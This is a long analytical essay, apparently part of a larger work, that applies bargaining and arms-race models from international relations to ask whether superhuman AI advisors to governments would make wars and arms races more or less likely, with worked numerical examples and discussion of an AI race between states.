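A superhuman advisor should make large military preparations much harder to hide. Forces, ammunition stocks and readiness leave traces in photographs, radio traffic, rail schedules, factory orders and hospital supplies. A state would have to disguise many of these traces consistently, and the advisor could combine faint ones that no human staff would have time to connect. Small preparations, new technology and the quality of untested troops, such as Japan's in 1904, would be harder to detect. Plans may exist only in a few people's heads. Lake and Wan note that even if a state revealed its battle plan, its rival would discount it, knowing that no state has a reason to reveal a real one.

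There is far less evidence of resolve, since it exists mainly in the minds of a few people who may not have decided yet whether they would fight. An advisor could study a leader's past decisions, his political position at home and how long his country's economy could sustain a war. But a bluffing leader can fake some of this evidence, and much of it would look the same whether or not the state was willing to fight. The best advice might then be a probability that the rival would fight, and A would still have to decide what to offer.

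### A reading that is right nine times in ten

Suppose A's advisor studies B and reports that it is firm or soft, and that the report is right 90 percent of the time in either case. A initially thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is soft, so without the report it would make the low offer and run a 40 percent risk of war. If the advisor reports that B is firm, the chance that B is soft drops to about 14 percent, so A offers 35 and there is no war. War now happens only when B is firm and the advisor mistakes it for soft, which reduces the risk from 40 percent to 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 percent.

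Now suppose that A initially sees only a 30 percent chance that B is soft. That is below 0.375, so A offers 35 and there is no war. If A has the same advisor and it reports that B is soft, A's estimate rises to about 79 percent and A switches to the low offer. If that report is wrong, B fights. The chance of this is 0.7 × 0.1, so the advisor raises the risk of war from zero to 7 percent.

Neither A nor its advisor makes an error of judgment in the second case. The reading raises A's average return from 65 to 70.7, so a loyal advisor should provide it and a sensible government should act on it. A soft B bears most of the loss, because it would have received 35 from a cautious A and now usually receives 10.

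The same arithmetic gives the risk at other levels of accuracy.

| How often the reading is right | Risk of war, 60% chance that B is soft | Risk of war, 30% chance that B is soft |
|---|---|---|
| No reading | 40% | 0% |
| 60% | 40% | 28% |
| 75% | 10% | 17.5% |
| 90% | 4% | 7% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the right-hand column, A ignores any reading that is right less than about 58 percent of the time. Once the reading is accurate enough to act on, the risk jumps to about 29 percent, then falls as accuracy improves. Perfect knowledge eliminates the risk in both columns. Most of the harm in this example therefore comes from an advisor accurate enough for A to rely on but well short of perfect.

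Published models contain similar results. *Learning to Fight* (Fey, 2015) shows that receiving a limited number of noisy signals about relative strength can leave a state at higher risk of war than receiving none, though learning does reduce the risk in the very long run. *Arms, Intelligence, and War* (Arena and Wolford, 2012) studies a state that can invest in both weapons and intelligence before it bargains with a rival whose resolve it does not know. It also finds that more intelligence does not always make war less likely.

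It is hard to say how often real rivals resemble each column. Better readings of a rival should prevent wars when governments already gamble that the rival is weak. But if a government has been cautious because its rival might be firm, a good but imperfect advisor could tempt it to gamble.

### Keeping the other side guessing

We have assumed so far that B lets A's advisor tell whether it is firm or soft, but B has little reason to allow this. A firm B gets 35 in every row of the table. A soft B gets 10 if A reads it perfectly and may get 35 if A is unsure. When the chance of softness is 30 percent, B gets 35 for certain if nobody can read it, but averages 27.5 if A reads it perfectly. B would therefore be better off keeping A from reading it, even though A's perfect knowledge would eliminate the risk of war. This depends on A making the only offer. B might welcome some openness if it could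 count on a share of the savings from avoiding war.

B's advisor would be good at preventing it. It could work out what A's advisor was likely to notice, test B's own activities for giveaways, and recommend decoys or changes of routine. It could also coach a soft government to behave in public as a firm one would. Suppose A's advisor is right 99 percent of the time against a careless rival but only 75 percent of the time against a well-advised one. The risk of war in the right-hand column then rises from 0.7 to 17.5 percent. Total concealment would bring the risk back to zero in that column but leave it at 40 percent in the other.

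Even if the two advisors are equally able, hiding a secret may be easier or harder than uncovering it, depending on the secret. A state that conceals a large army has to disguise every trace of it, while its rival may need to find only one that does not fit. Resolve seems easier to hide than to detect, since there is less to disguise. If so, equally able advisors would leave governments better informed about each other's forces but still unsure of each other's willingness to fight. *AI prediction services and risks of war* compares efforts to defeat an advisor to the new kinds of secrecy and espionage, such as hacking, that states may turn to once satellites have made the physical world easier to see.

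States may even create uncertainty where there was none. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that start with no private information, choose how much to invest in their militaries, and then bargain. In a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this uncertainty creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori think this helps explain why governments spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about the balance of power.

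Advisors may not be able to eliminate secrets between rival states, because states can create new ones. Even if an advisor uncovered every secret its rival holds today, the rival could respond by varying its forces or budgets in ways that nobody could have predicted. Lindsey (2016) reaches a compatible conclusion by a different argument. He shows that under broad conditions states often fail to disclose information about themselves and to gather it about their opponents, so the ability to collect intelligence does not remove the link between uncertainty and war.

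### Can two well-advised states both expect to win?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey claimed in *The Causes of War* that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". If so, advisors that got both states to agree on their relative strength would remove the usual cause of war. But the claim cannot cover every case. In the firm-or-soft example, A and B agree exactly on who would probably win, yet they may still fight because A is unsure how much B minds the losses a war would bring.

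It is also unclear whether fully rational governments could disagree in the way Blainey describes. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot "agree to disagree". If their estimates and their rationality are common knowledge between them, their estimates must be the same, because each treats the other's estimate as evidence. If a doctor I trust as much as myself is far gloomier about my patient than I am, she has probably seen something I missed.

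*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) applies this kind of reasoning to war and illustrates it with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. Alice rolls a 4 and at first likes her chances. But Bob would not play with a 3 or less, so if he is willing to play, he has at least a 4, and the best she can hope for is a tie. She should refuse, and by the same reasoning so should Bob with a 4. If both would play only with a 5 or a 6, then a 5 can at best tie, so neither should play with a 5 either. That leaves only 6s, and two 6s tie, so both would pay the fee for nothing and neither should ever play.

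A general who has had a good report on his troops is in Alice's position. If the enemy is also willing to fight, it has probably had good reports too. Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism alone cannot cause war between rational states if both know that war is wasteful, war requires both to stand firm, and either can choose a settlement instead. They extend the result to some leaders who process information imperfectly. Their argument favors superhuman advisors, which should remember to ask why the enemy is so confident when human staffs may forget.

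In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar replied that the proof assumes each state can impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight than accept the terms, which a state can't do in a real crisis. They return to the standard model, in which one state makes an offer and the other knows its own strength. The state making the offer counts as optimistic if it is so confident that its opponent is weak that it makes a low offer. The opponent counts as optimistic if it is strong. War happens if and only if both are optimistic.

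Their threshold fits the earlier case, in which B did not know whether A's chance of winning was 0.6 or 0.8, and fighting cost each side 10. The threshold is the difference between the two chances, divided by the sum of that difference and the total cost of war. The two sides' costs add up to 0.2 of the prize, so the threshold is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2), or one half. B gambled because it put the chance that A was strong at one in four, which is below the threshold.

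Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, argue that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor sufficient for one. Part of their disagreement with Slantchev and Tarar is over the word "optimistic". Slantchev and Tarar apply it to a strong state that knows it is strong, but no advisor could correct that state's optimism, because it is right. On the substance, Slantchev and Tarar seem to have the stronger argument, since a state usually cannot stop an attacker just by preferring to negotiate, unless it is prepared to concede what the attacker wants. Better reasoning could still remove the optimism that comes from ignoring what the other side's confidence means, but it would not remove the gamble of making a low offer.

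Aumann's theorem also assumes that the two estimates are common knowledge, but rival advisors' estimates would not be. A state's willingness to fight reveals something about what it expects, though it can bluff about that willingness too.

Bas and Schub's research offers some evidence from actual disputes that conflict is more likely when both rivals have a secret ally. But states that expect a fight are also more likely to look for secret allies, so the alliances may partly reflect conflicts that were coming anyway. An advisor that reasoned as Alice does might suspect a hidden ally if a rival was strangely confident, and could advise caution before it knew who the ally was.

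## Does a clearer view of the future make preventive war more likely?

Better forecasting could make the commitment problem worse, because an advisor that sees further ahead will also see a coming decline sooner.

### Why the rising state's promise fails

Suppose A is the stronger state today and B is about to overtake it. To avoid a preventive war, B promises A a generous share of the prize for years to come. But both governments can work out that a stronger B would demand a new division, leaving A with little more than it could win by fighting from its weaker position. So A doesn't believe the promise and attacks now.

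B's leaders may be sincere, but they cannot bind a later government, or even themselves once their position has improved.

Fearon points out that A need not fear an attack to start a preventive war. In his model, neither state would fight after B's rise, but A goes to war before then because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept. Even if an advisor could assure A's leaders that B would never attack, they would still have a reason to fight.

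Powell turns this into a general condition. To keep A from attacking, B has to offer A at least as much as A could get by fighting now. The most B can offer is everything the prize yields in the current period, plus whatever is left in later periods after B takes as much as it could then get by fighting. A would not believe a larger promise, because keeping it would require B to accept less than it could win. If the most B can offer is less than A can get by fighting now, there is war.

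Let *V* be the value of the prize over all periods, with a yield of 1 per period. Let δ be the discount factor, meaning what one unit received next period is worth today. Let *M*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) and *M*<sub>B</sub>(*t*) be what each state could secure by fighting in period *t*. A then fights if

*M*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) > 1 + δ[*V* − *M*<sub>B</sub>(*t*+1)]

which Powell rearranges as

δ*M*<sub>B</sub>(*t*+1) − *M*<sub>B</sub>(*t*) > *V* − [*M*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) + *M*<sub>B</sub>(*t*)]

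The left side is roughly how much B's power grows in one period, and the right side is what the two states would together save by not fighting. War results when the shift in power is larger than the saving.

### A fall from 70 to 30 percent

Suppose state A and a rival dispute a prize that yields 1 per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole stream is worth 10. A war settles the dispute permanently, and the winner keeps the whole prize. A has a 0.7 chance of winning and loses 0.5 by fighting, so war is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 = 6.5 to A.

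Now suppose A's chance of winning will drop to 0.3 next period and stay there. War will then be worth only 2.5 to A, and B will have no reason to give A more than that. The most A can get from peace is all of this period's yield followed by that settlement, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25. War now is worth 6.5, so A fights. If A's chance stayed at 0.7, peace could be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 6.5 = 6.85, and the two sides could settle.

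B would gladly compensate A to avoid the war, but it would have to give A 4.25 this period to make up the difference, and the prize yields only 1.

The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If A's chance fell by 3 percentage points a period instead of 40 at once, B would have to give A 0.92 of the first period's yield to keep the peace, which it could do. After about 14 periods A would be just as weak as after the sudden drop, but it would never have stood to lose enough in a single period to make war worthwhile.

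### Other sudden shifts

In Powell's other two cases, pre-emptive attacks and quarrels over strategic territory, the shift in power is less obvious. A state that negotiates when it could have struck first gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a shift in power. For strategic territory, Fearon found that if each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the two states never fight. One state keeps demanding more, each time asking for the most the other will accept without fighting. War can break out when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly.

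In all three cases, the more destructive war is, the larger the shift needed to cause it. If war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize and both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the threshold is *d*/(1 − *d*). If war destroys a tenth of the prize, the threshold is about 11 percentage points. That shift could come from a rival's growth, the advantage of striking first over being struck, or control of the pass. Powell doubts that many pieces of territory matter that much.

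He also describes a case in which a state could gain from war even if the balance of power stayed the same. Suppose A already holds the whole prize but has to spend 0.4 per period on arms to deter B. Over all periods, that spending totals 4 and leaves A with 6. A war is worth 6.5 to A, because A could stop paying for deterrence if it won. President Eisenhower seems to have considered this argument in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state about the burden of being permanently ready to inflict more damage on the Soviet Union than it could inflict on the United States. A long-range forecast of military spending could therefore give a state a reason for war even if the state didn't expect to lose relative power.

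A similar problem can arise inside a government. In another of Powell's models, a ruling faction fights because victory would improve its chances of staying in office, and because its domestic rivals cannot promise to treat it as well if it loses power peacefully. This is a more precise version of the earlier objection about the dictator who wants a war to secure his position.

### When nobody knows whether the fall will come

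The example has assumed that both sides know A's chance of winning will fall. Suppose instead that they know only that it will fall with probability *q*, and will learn whether it falls after A decides whether to fight. Peace is then worth up to 6.85 − 3.6*q* to A. If *q* is above about 0.097, that is less than 6.5 and A fights; otherwise it settles.

At *q* = 0.05, B can prevent war by giving A 0.83 of this period's yield, and the risk of war is zero. If both governments have advisors that can foresee whether the fall will come, the two sides settle in the 95 cases out of 100 where the advisors report that it won't. A attacks in the other five, so foresight raises the risk of war from zero to 5 percent.

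At *q* = 0.2 the effect reverses. Without foresight, B would need to give A 1.37 this period but has only 1 to give, so A is certain to attack. With foresight, A attacks only if the fall is coming, so the risk drops from 100 to 20 percent.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- War ends the dispute permanently, and a war next period would cost the same as a war now.
- B cannot borrow, and can pay A only out of what the prize yields.
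- Neither state can do anything to prevent the fall or slow it down.
- After this period, B keeps everything that the two sides save by not fighting.

The last assumption strongly affects the threshold. Suppose B also loses 0.5 from war and makes the most generous promise that A could believe. A would then receive 3.5 after a fall and 7.5 without one. It would still attack if it knew the fall was coming, but if it were uncertain, it would now refrain from attacking for any *q* up to about 0.35.

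| Chance of the fall | Risk of war without foresight, B keeps the savings | Risk of war without foresight, B shares them as far as it credibly can | Risk of war with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Foresight therefore makes war more likely when a state would otherwise have accepted the risk of decline, and less likely when it would have attacked out of fear of a decline that might never come. Going by the second column, foresight prevents 80 wars in every hundred rivalries with a 20 percent chance of a fall, and causes five in every hundred with a 5 percent chance. It would cause more wars than it prevents only if there were more than 16 times as many rivalries of the second kind. There may be that many, since most states in most years do not face a sudden collapse in their relative strength.

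B would prefer A not to have this foresight when a fall in A's relative power is unlikely. If B alone knew that it was about to become much stronger, it would keep quiet, accept a slightly worse settlement for one period and take its gains afterwards. A loyal advisor to A would try to find out whether B was about to become stronger.

Leaders may also be wrong about *q*. One who believes the chance of decline is 30 percent when it is 5 might start a war that a well-calibrated advisor would have talked him out of. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty about an opponent's military characteristics promotes peace when the available information justifies it, but that leaders and their staffs often claim more precision than they have, and this false certainty can make war more likely. He finds such errors most common when diplomatic officials are left out of the estimates and when leaders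 have no combat experience. Superhuman advisors should be much less prone to false precision. But better calibration cannot prevent the war at *q* = 0.05, because the forecast that leads to it is already certain and correct.

### What past shifts in power suggest

It is hard to test whether expected decline causes wars, because leaders' expectations are harder to measure than actual changes in power. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) uses a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and substitutes these forecasts for leaders' expectations. When a state's forecast chance of winning a future war goes up, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it. This supports the theory if leaders expected roughly what the model forecasts.

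Uncertainty about future power shifts seems to make preventive war less likely. Bas and Schub note in *Peaceful Uncertainty* (2017) that most models of the commitment problem assume states know about these shifts in advance. In their own model, each state estimates future shifts from its own and its rival's past and present strength, and keeps revising the estimate. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the older models predict, and a state that suddenly gains an advantage is less of a threat to peace. Their tests on power shifts and wars between states support the model.

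This is some of the best evidence that clearer foresight could be dangerous. If the older models predict too many wars because they assume that states know more about the future than they do, then advisors that gave states that knowledge would make the models more accurate. This inference goes beyond what Bas and Schub tested, since no government in their data had such an advisor. Their result is also an average over many cases, and the example above shows how uncertainty can prevent war in one rivalry and cause it in another.

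Uncertainty can also protect a rising state by hiding why negotiations are slow. *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, a doctoral dissertation, observes that large shifts in power often pass without war, and examines how states improve their bargaining position by deliberately stalling. Negotiations also drag on for innocent reasons, so a declining state may tolerate a delay while it can't tell whether the delay is deliberate. An advisor that could recognise deliberate stalling early would give the declining state a reason to attack while it still had the advantage.

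### Growth that a state chooses

So far we have assumed that neither state chooses B's rise. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state decides to make. If a rival can see that decision perfectly, it can threaten to attack before the investment makes the state stronger. The state then doesn't invest, which prevents both the shift in power and the war.

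The same numbers can illustrate a simple version of their argument. Suppose B can arm secretly at a cost of 1.8, which would cut A's chance of winning next period from 0.7 to 0.3. War costs each side 0.5, and A takes this period's yield if there is peace. If A can detect B arming, it will attack at once, and B is better off not arming because it would pay for the weapons and still fight at the old odds.

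If A cannot see whether B is arming, neither state can safely stick to one policy. B would arm if A never attacked, and A would attack if B always armed. In equilibrium, B arms about 10 percent of the time and A attacks half the time, so about nine in ten of A's attacks come when B isn't arming. If A could always see whether B was arming, the risk of war would fall from 50 percent to zero.

Debs and Monteiro likewise conclude that a state may attack preventively without conclusive evidence that its rival is arming. They add that the more effective such attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. Their main historical case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Superhuman advisors would be most useful in such cases, provided they could detect an arms programme early enough for the threat of attack to deter the rival. The peace would be uncomfortable for B, which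 would stay weak because it knew that A was watching.

New weapons can combine both problems. Bas and Coe's *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012) models a technology that one state has and its rival might acquire. In the model, war is more likely when the resulting shift in power would be large, likely and durable. An advisor could report each of these more accurately, and each report could be reassuring or alarming.

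### What early warning can buy

However, early warning also gives governments time to look for an alternative to war. If both sides can see a shift in power coming years ahead, B can start compensating A or agree to grow more slowly. Whether this prevents war depends on how the two sides use the time.

Regular payments alone do not solve the problem. Suppose the advisors foresee, eight periods ahead, that A's chance of winning will fall from 0.7 to 0.3. B could give A the entire yield for all eight periods. Together with the poor settlement that follows, this would be worth about 6.8 to A today, more than the 6.5 it could get from fighting. But A could take seven payments and attack in the eighth period, just before its chance of winning fell. It would then face the original choice between a war worth 6.5 and a peace worth 3.25, so the warning would delay the war but not prevent it.

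A large last-minute payment could work if B were able to borrow. B would have to raise 3.25 against its future income, but would still end up better off than if it fought. Lenders would have to believe that B would repay them once it was much more powerful, and B would have to be sure that A would not take the money and attack anyway.

Transfers that change the later balance of power look more promising. If B gave up a fortified position that kept A's future chance of winning at 0.67 instead of 0.3, A could accept peace even if B kept all the savings. Slower growth by B would have the same effect, since a decline of 3 points a period in A's chance of winning does not lead to war in the example. This would require about 14 periods of warning, which is a good argument for long-range forecasts.

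Limits on growth work best when B controls the source of its growth and A can detect cheating while it is still strong enough to respond. A then needs little trust in B's promise, because breaking it would bring the attack that B is trying to avoid. A weapons programme might meet these conditions, but population growth and industrial development mostly don't, since few governments would agree to keep their people poorer to reassure a rival.

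Time could also help A learn what B wants. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether its rival's aims conflict with its own. The declining state can adopt limited containment instead of going to war. This leaves a hostile rival with less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In this model, preventive war makes sense only when the declining state knows that its rival's goals are incompatible with its own. An advisor that read intentions well would therefore rule out many wars, but it would sometimes give A the knowledge that makes war rational. Even if the advisor read B's current leaders correctly, A would learn little from that about who will govern B in 20 years.

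### When the coming shift is AI itself

Some people who study AI expect a shift in power much larger than any in these examples. They worry that the first state to build AI far more capable than any human could pull so far ahead in science, industry and weapons that no other state could hold it to an agreement. Governments mostly keep their promises because others can retaliate or impose sanctions, and neither would deter a state that far ahead. Its rivals could be much better off if it shared the benefits of its AI, but it could not convince them that it would.

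Suppose A's chance of winning in the example falls to zero. Peace is then worth only 1 to A, this period's yield. A would prefer peace only if its losses from war exceeded 6, on a scale where the prize is worth 10. Losses in a nuclear war would surely be greater than that, but a government might hope to keep them smaller by using sabotage or a limited strike.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that states would go to war over a rival's AI programme. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligent AI are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Eliminating a rival's programme may not be feasible. The leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. But Rendall et al. note that the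 United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again if it could plainly see that its rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

The first of these doubts would no longer apply once leaders had superhuman advisors. Leaders who consulted such a system daily would not think of superhuman AI as science fiction, and the system could tell them how fast the rival's was likely to improve. The assumption that the two advisors are equally good applies only to the present. If one side's systems were improving faster, current equality would not reassure the slower side, which might conclude that it had only a few months to act.

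Good advice could also calm this fear, if the fear is exaggerated. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find a rival's submarines or build a perfect missile defence, even if a superintelligent system directed those attempts. They also cite analysts who think espionage would quickly erode any lead. An accurate advisor would tell the lagging state that it could safely wait if these arguments are right, but would confirm its fear if they are wrong.

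*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. This resembles the hopeful case in Debs and Monteiro, where a visible investment and a believable threat make war unnecessary. But Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, asked what would have to change for the plan to meet the conditions for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a programme, and a strike on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state.

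For the threat to work, each side has to know roughly how close the other is to the line that would trigger an attack. Satellite images show data centres but not a better algorithm or a system that a laboratory has kept for internal use. Advisors might infer some of this from purchases, electricity use and the movements of researchers. If they could not, A would again have to guess whether B was secretly arming, with much more at stake.

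Taiwan is a possible flashpoint because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. In an undergraduate thesis, *How does uncertainty over a critical asset*, Feng (2025) models a three-way dispute over a resource that might change the future balance of power. The more promising the resource looks, the more likely a war involving all three states becomes. But if the resource would change the balance too much, the rising power tends to avoid anything that risks war, presumably because it expects the United States to intervene. In this case, a clear and alarming forecast might make a rising state more careful.

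The United States may also be exaggerating the contest. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they think the talk of a race comes mostly from American companies and officials. A good advisor might lower Washington's estimate of that danger. But if China's advisor correctly reported that the United States was racing, China might feel forced to join in.

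## Would better foresight slow an arms race or speed it up?

Two governments can end up in an arms race even if neither wants anything the other has. Before 1914, Britain depended on imports and needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. Britain could not protect itself without threatening others, and Jervis (1978) uses this example to explain the security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. When Germany began building a powerful fleet, the British saw the threat to themselves but often overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to the Royal Navy.

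Jervis argues that the security dilemma is much stronger when leaders do not understand it. Such leaders assume that others can see their good intentions, as Acheson did in 1950, and think that arming costs them only money. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author recommended building and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build. A superhuman advisor would probably consider that possibility.

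### Attack, defence and what weapons reveal

Jervis argues that the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence. These two factors give four cases. The table adds what better analysis might change in each, which is an inference from his argument.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
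|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | A state can protect itself only by threatening others. Analysis may confirm that the danger is real. | Rivals alarm each other, but both can be fairly safe. Analysis can help distinguish a frightened rival from an aggressive one. |
| **Weapons look different** | Peaceful states can arm without threatening anyone, but an aggressor may still win. Analysis can give earlier warning. | States have little reason to race. Analysis matters most if leaders have not realised how safe they are. |

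Better analysis could help most when leaders are wrong about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Before 1914, Europe's leaders expected attackers to win quickly, as Prussia had under Bismarck. They spent heavily on arms, reacted sharply to each other's increases and prepared to strike first. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks leaders who knew this would have hurried to man their own defences instead of invading, though he accepts that war might have come anyway.

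Accurate advice would be less desirable if attackers really did have the advantage. Jervis says the 1950s, when nuclear forces were vulnerable, would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how much they could gain by striking first.

An advisor could not always tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Egypt needed anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover its attack on Israel in 1973. An advisor might do better by studying a state's plans for using its weapons, if it could discover them.

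### A race from fear and a race from temptation

Suppose two states decide at the same time whether to arm. If both show restraint, each gets 10 points. If only one arms, it gets 8 and its rival gets 0. If both arm, each gets 4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who eat well if they all work together to trap a stag, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry.

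Suppose a state gets 10 if both sides show restraint, 8 if it alone arms, 4 if both arm, and 0 if only its rival arms. Let *p* be the chance that the rival shows restraint. Restraint is then worth 10*p* and arming is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above two-thirds. A government that thinks the chance is 50 percent will arm, because it expects 6 from arming and only 5 from restraint. If its advisor convinces it that the chance is really 80 percent, it will expect 8 from restraint and 7.2 from arming. When both governments have overestimated the danger, correcting their estimates can end the race.

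However, *p* depends partly on what the rival expects. If each government expects the other to arm, both will arm, and both forecasts will be correct. An advisor could accurately predict the rival's build-ups for years without bringing the race closer to an end. To help end it, the advisor would also have to explain that the rival was arming out of fear, and help its own government change what the rival expected.

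Early warning can help even if neither side becomes more trusting. Jervis thinks the main driver of the dilemma is fear of being exploited, the outcome with a payoff of 0 here. If an advisor could detect a build-up early enough for its government to catch up, and this raised the payoff for being caught unarmed from 0 to 3, restraint would be better whenever *p* is above one-third.

If arming alone gives a state 12 instead of 8, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. When the rival shows restraint, a state gets 12 by arming and 10 by showing restraint. When the rival arms, it gets 4 by arming and 0 by showing restraint. Arming is better either way, so a perfect forecast of the rival's choice doesn't change what either state does. Both arm and get 4, although both would have got 10 if they had shown restraint.

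The states may still cooperate if they face the same choice repeatedly. A state that arms secretly gains 2 in each period until its rival finds out, then loses 6 in every later period if the rival responds by arming permanently. With a discount factor of 0.8, arming secretly leaves the state worse off if the rival would respond after six periods or fewer. An advisor's ability to detect secret arming would therefore matter more here than its understanding of the rival's fears.

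### How a peaceful state can show what it wants

These games correspond roughly to the spiral and deterrence models described earlier. Conciliation can calm a rival with stag hunt payoffs, but one with prisoner's dilemma payoffs will exploit it. An advisor that could tell these rivals apart would be very valuable, but one that merely taught leaders about the security dilemma could do harm. Jervis attributes Britain's approach to Hitler partly to British beliefs about what had caused the First World War. Britain tried to satisfy Germany's legitimate grievances, which might have worked with an insecure state but helped an aggressor.

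*Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) models states that do not know each other's motives and shows that an arms build-up can rationally increase fear, even without psychological bias. It also examines when states that only want security can reduce that fear by not building. In those cases, restraint can credibly signal their motives. A superhuman advisor would still have reason to worry about a build-up, but it should be better than human staff at noticing when a rival had chosen not to build something it could have built.

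Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, describes the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model and follows Jervis on what makes it more or less severe. When weapons for attack and defence differ, a state can show peaceful motives by choosing defensive ones. Coastal guns and fixed fortifications, for example, protect a country but are of little use for conquest. This signal is weaker than it looks, because an aggressor may fortify one border before attacking across another.

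The size of an arsenal can be even more misleading. Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) models a state that wants only security facing one that values conquest. The security-seeking state arms more on average, because the greedy one has no reason to pay for a large army it could not use. An advisor that took heavy spending as proof of greed would often mistake the security-seeking state for the greedy one.

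### Fear that spreads by reasoning

In the stag hunt above, each side knew the other's payoffs. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how much can go wrong when each side is slightly unsure of them. Suppose new weapons would cost a state anything from 0 to 10, with every figure equally likely, and only that state knows its own cost. A state loses 12 if it is caught unarmed and gains 0.1 if it is the only one armed. One state in a hundred has a cost below 0.1 and will arm whatever its rival does. The others would prefer that neither side armed.

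If there is a 1 percent chance that a rival is a state that always arms, arming is worthwhile for any state whose cost of arming is below about 0.22, which is 2.2 percent of states. Once states expect all of those to arm, arming becomes worthwhile for 3.6 percent. Repeating this reasoning raises the share to 5.3 percent and, by the eighteenth round, to every state. Both sides then arm, though very likely neither wanted to.

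The states in Baliga and Sjöström's model make no errors of reasoning. A human staff might stop after two or three rounds of reasoning, conclude that the rival was probably peaceful, and leave its country unarmed. A superhuman advisor that expected its counterpart to reason equally well could follow the reasoning to the end. Better reasoning might therefore start an arms race that cruder reasoning would have avoided. Nobody has tested this with governments or AI advisors.

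Fear can stop spreading if one side's preferences become common knowledge. If A's advisor learns privately that B is peaceful, that is not enough, because B may still fear that A will arm.

Talking can also help states avoid an arms race. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two states exchange messages that cost nothing before deciding whether to arm. The few states that find arming cheapest claim to be peaceful and then arm. States that find it expensive, by far the largest group, make the same claim truthfully. Those in between send a tough message. If both states send tough messages, neither arms, because each has shown that it is not one of the states that always arm. If one sends a tough message and the other a peaceful one, both arm.

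The in-between states will sound tough because they care most about matching what the rival does, and a tough message lets them predict this. If states that always arm are rare enough, talk reduces the chance of an arms race from 100% to almost zero. Talk worked less well in the earlier bargaining example because a soft state could get a better settlement by pretending to be firm, and had no offsetting need to coordinate with its rival.

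This depends on both governments interpreting tough talk in the same, rather strange way. Two superhuman advisors might find such an arrangement more easily than diplomats. Baliga and Sjöström also point out that talk achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. They contrast Britain's apparently sincere proposal in 1912 to pause warship building, which Germany rejected, with the naval agreement Hitler signed in 1935 without intending to keep it.

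### How far a race goes

Weapons accumulate from year to year, so a race may stop once neither side could gain enough by building a little more. In one of Fearon's models, an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many weapons as the defender. If *m* is 1.5, two equal states build until they have 3 units each. A state that cheated by building one more unit would have 4, but it would need 4.5 to win. If *m* is only 1.1, they stop at 11 units each. As *m* approaches 1, the race goes on forever.

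Better detection lets both sides stop arming sooner. Suppose *m* is 1.5 and a state could add 4 units before its rival noticed and responded. By the same arithmetic, each side would need 9 units to be safe, but only 3 if advisors could detect every build-up after the first unit. This is one of the stronger reasons to expect superhuman advisors to slow arms races, provided they can detect weapons as they are built. But Fearon also finds that states may fight at the outset if reaching a stable level of arms would be too expensive. This resembles Powell's case of a war fought to escape the cost of deterrence.

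Knowing what arms a rival already has may not be enough for lasting peace. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, study two states that choose their arms at the same time, see each other's choices, and then decide whether to fight. If both keep the peace by choosing the same level, either could save money by choosing slightly less, since a small advantage would not make a costly war worthwhile for the other. But if one state cuts its forces too far, the other can gain by arming heavily and attacking.

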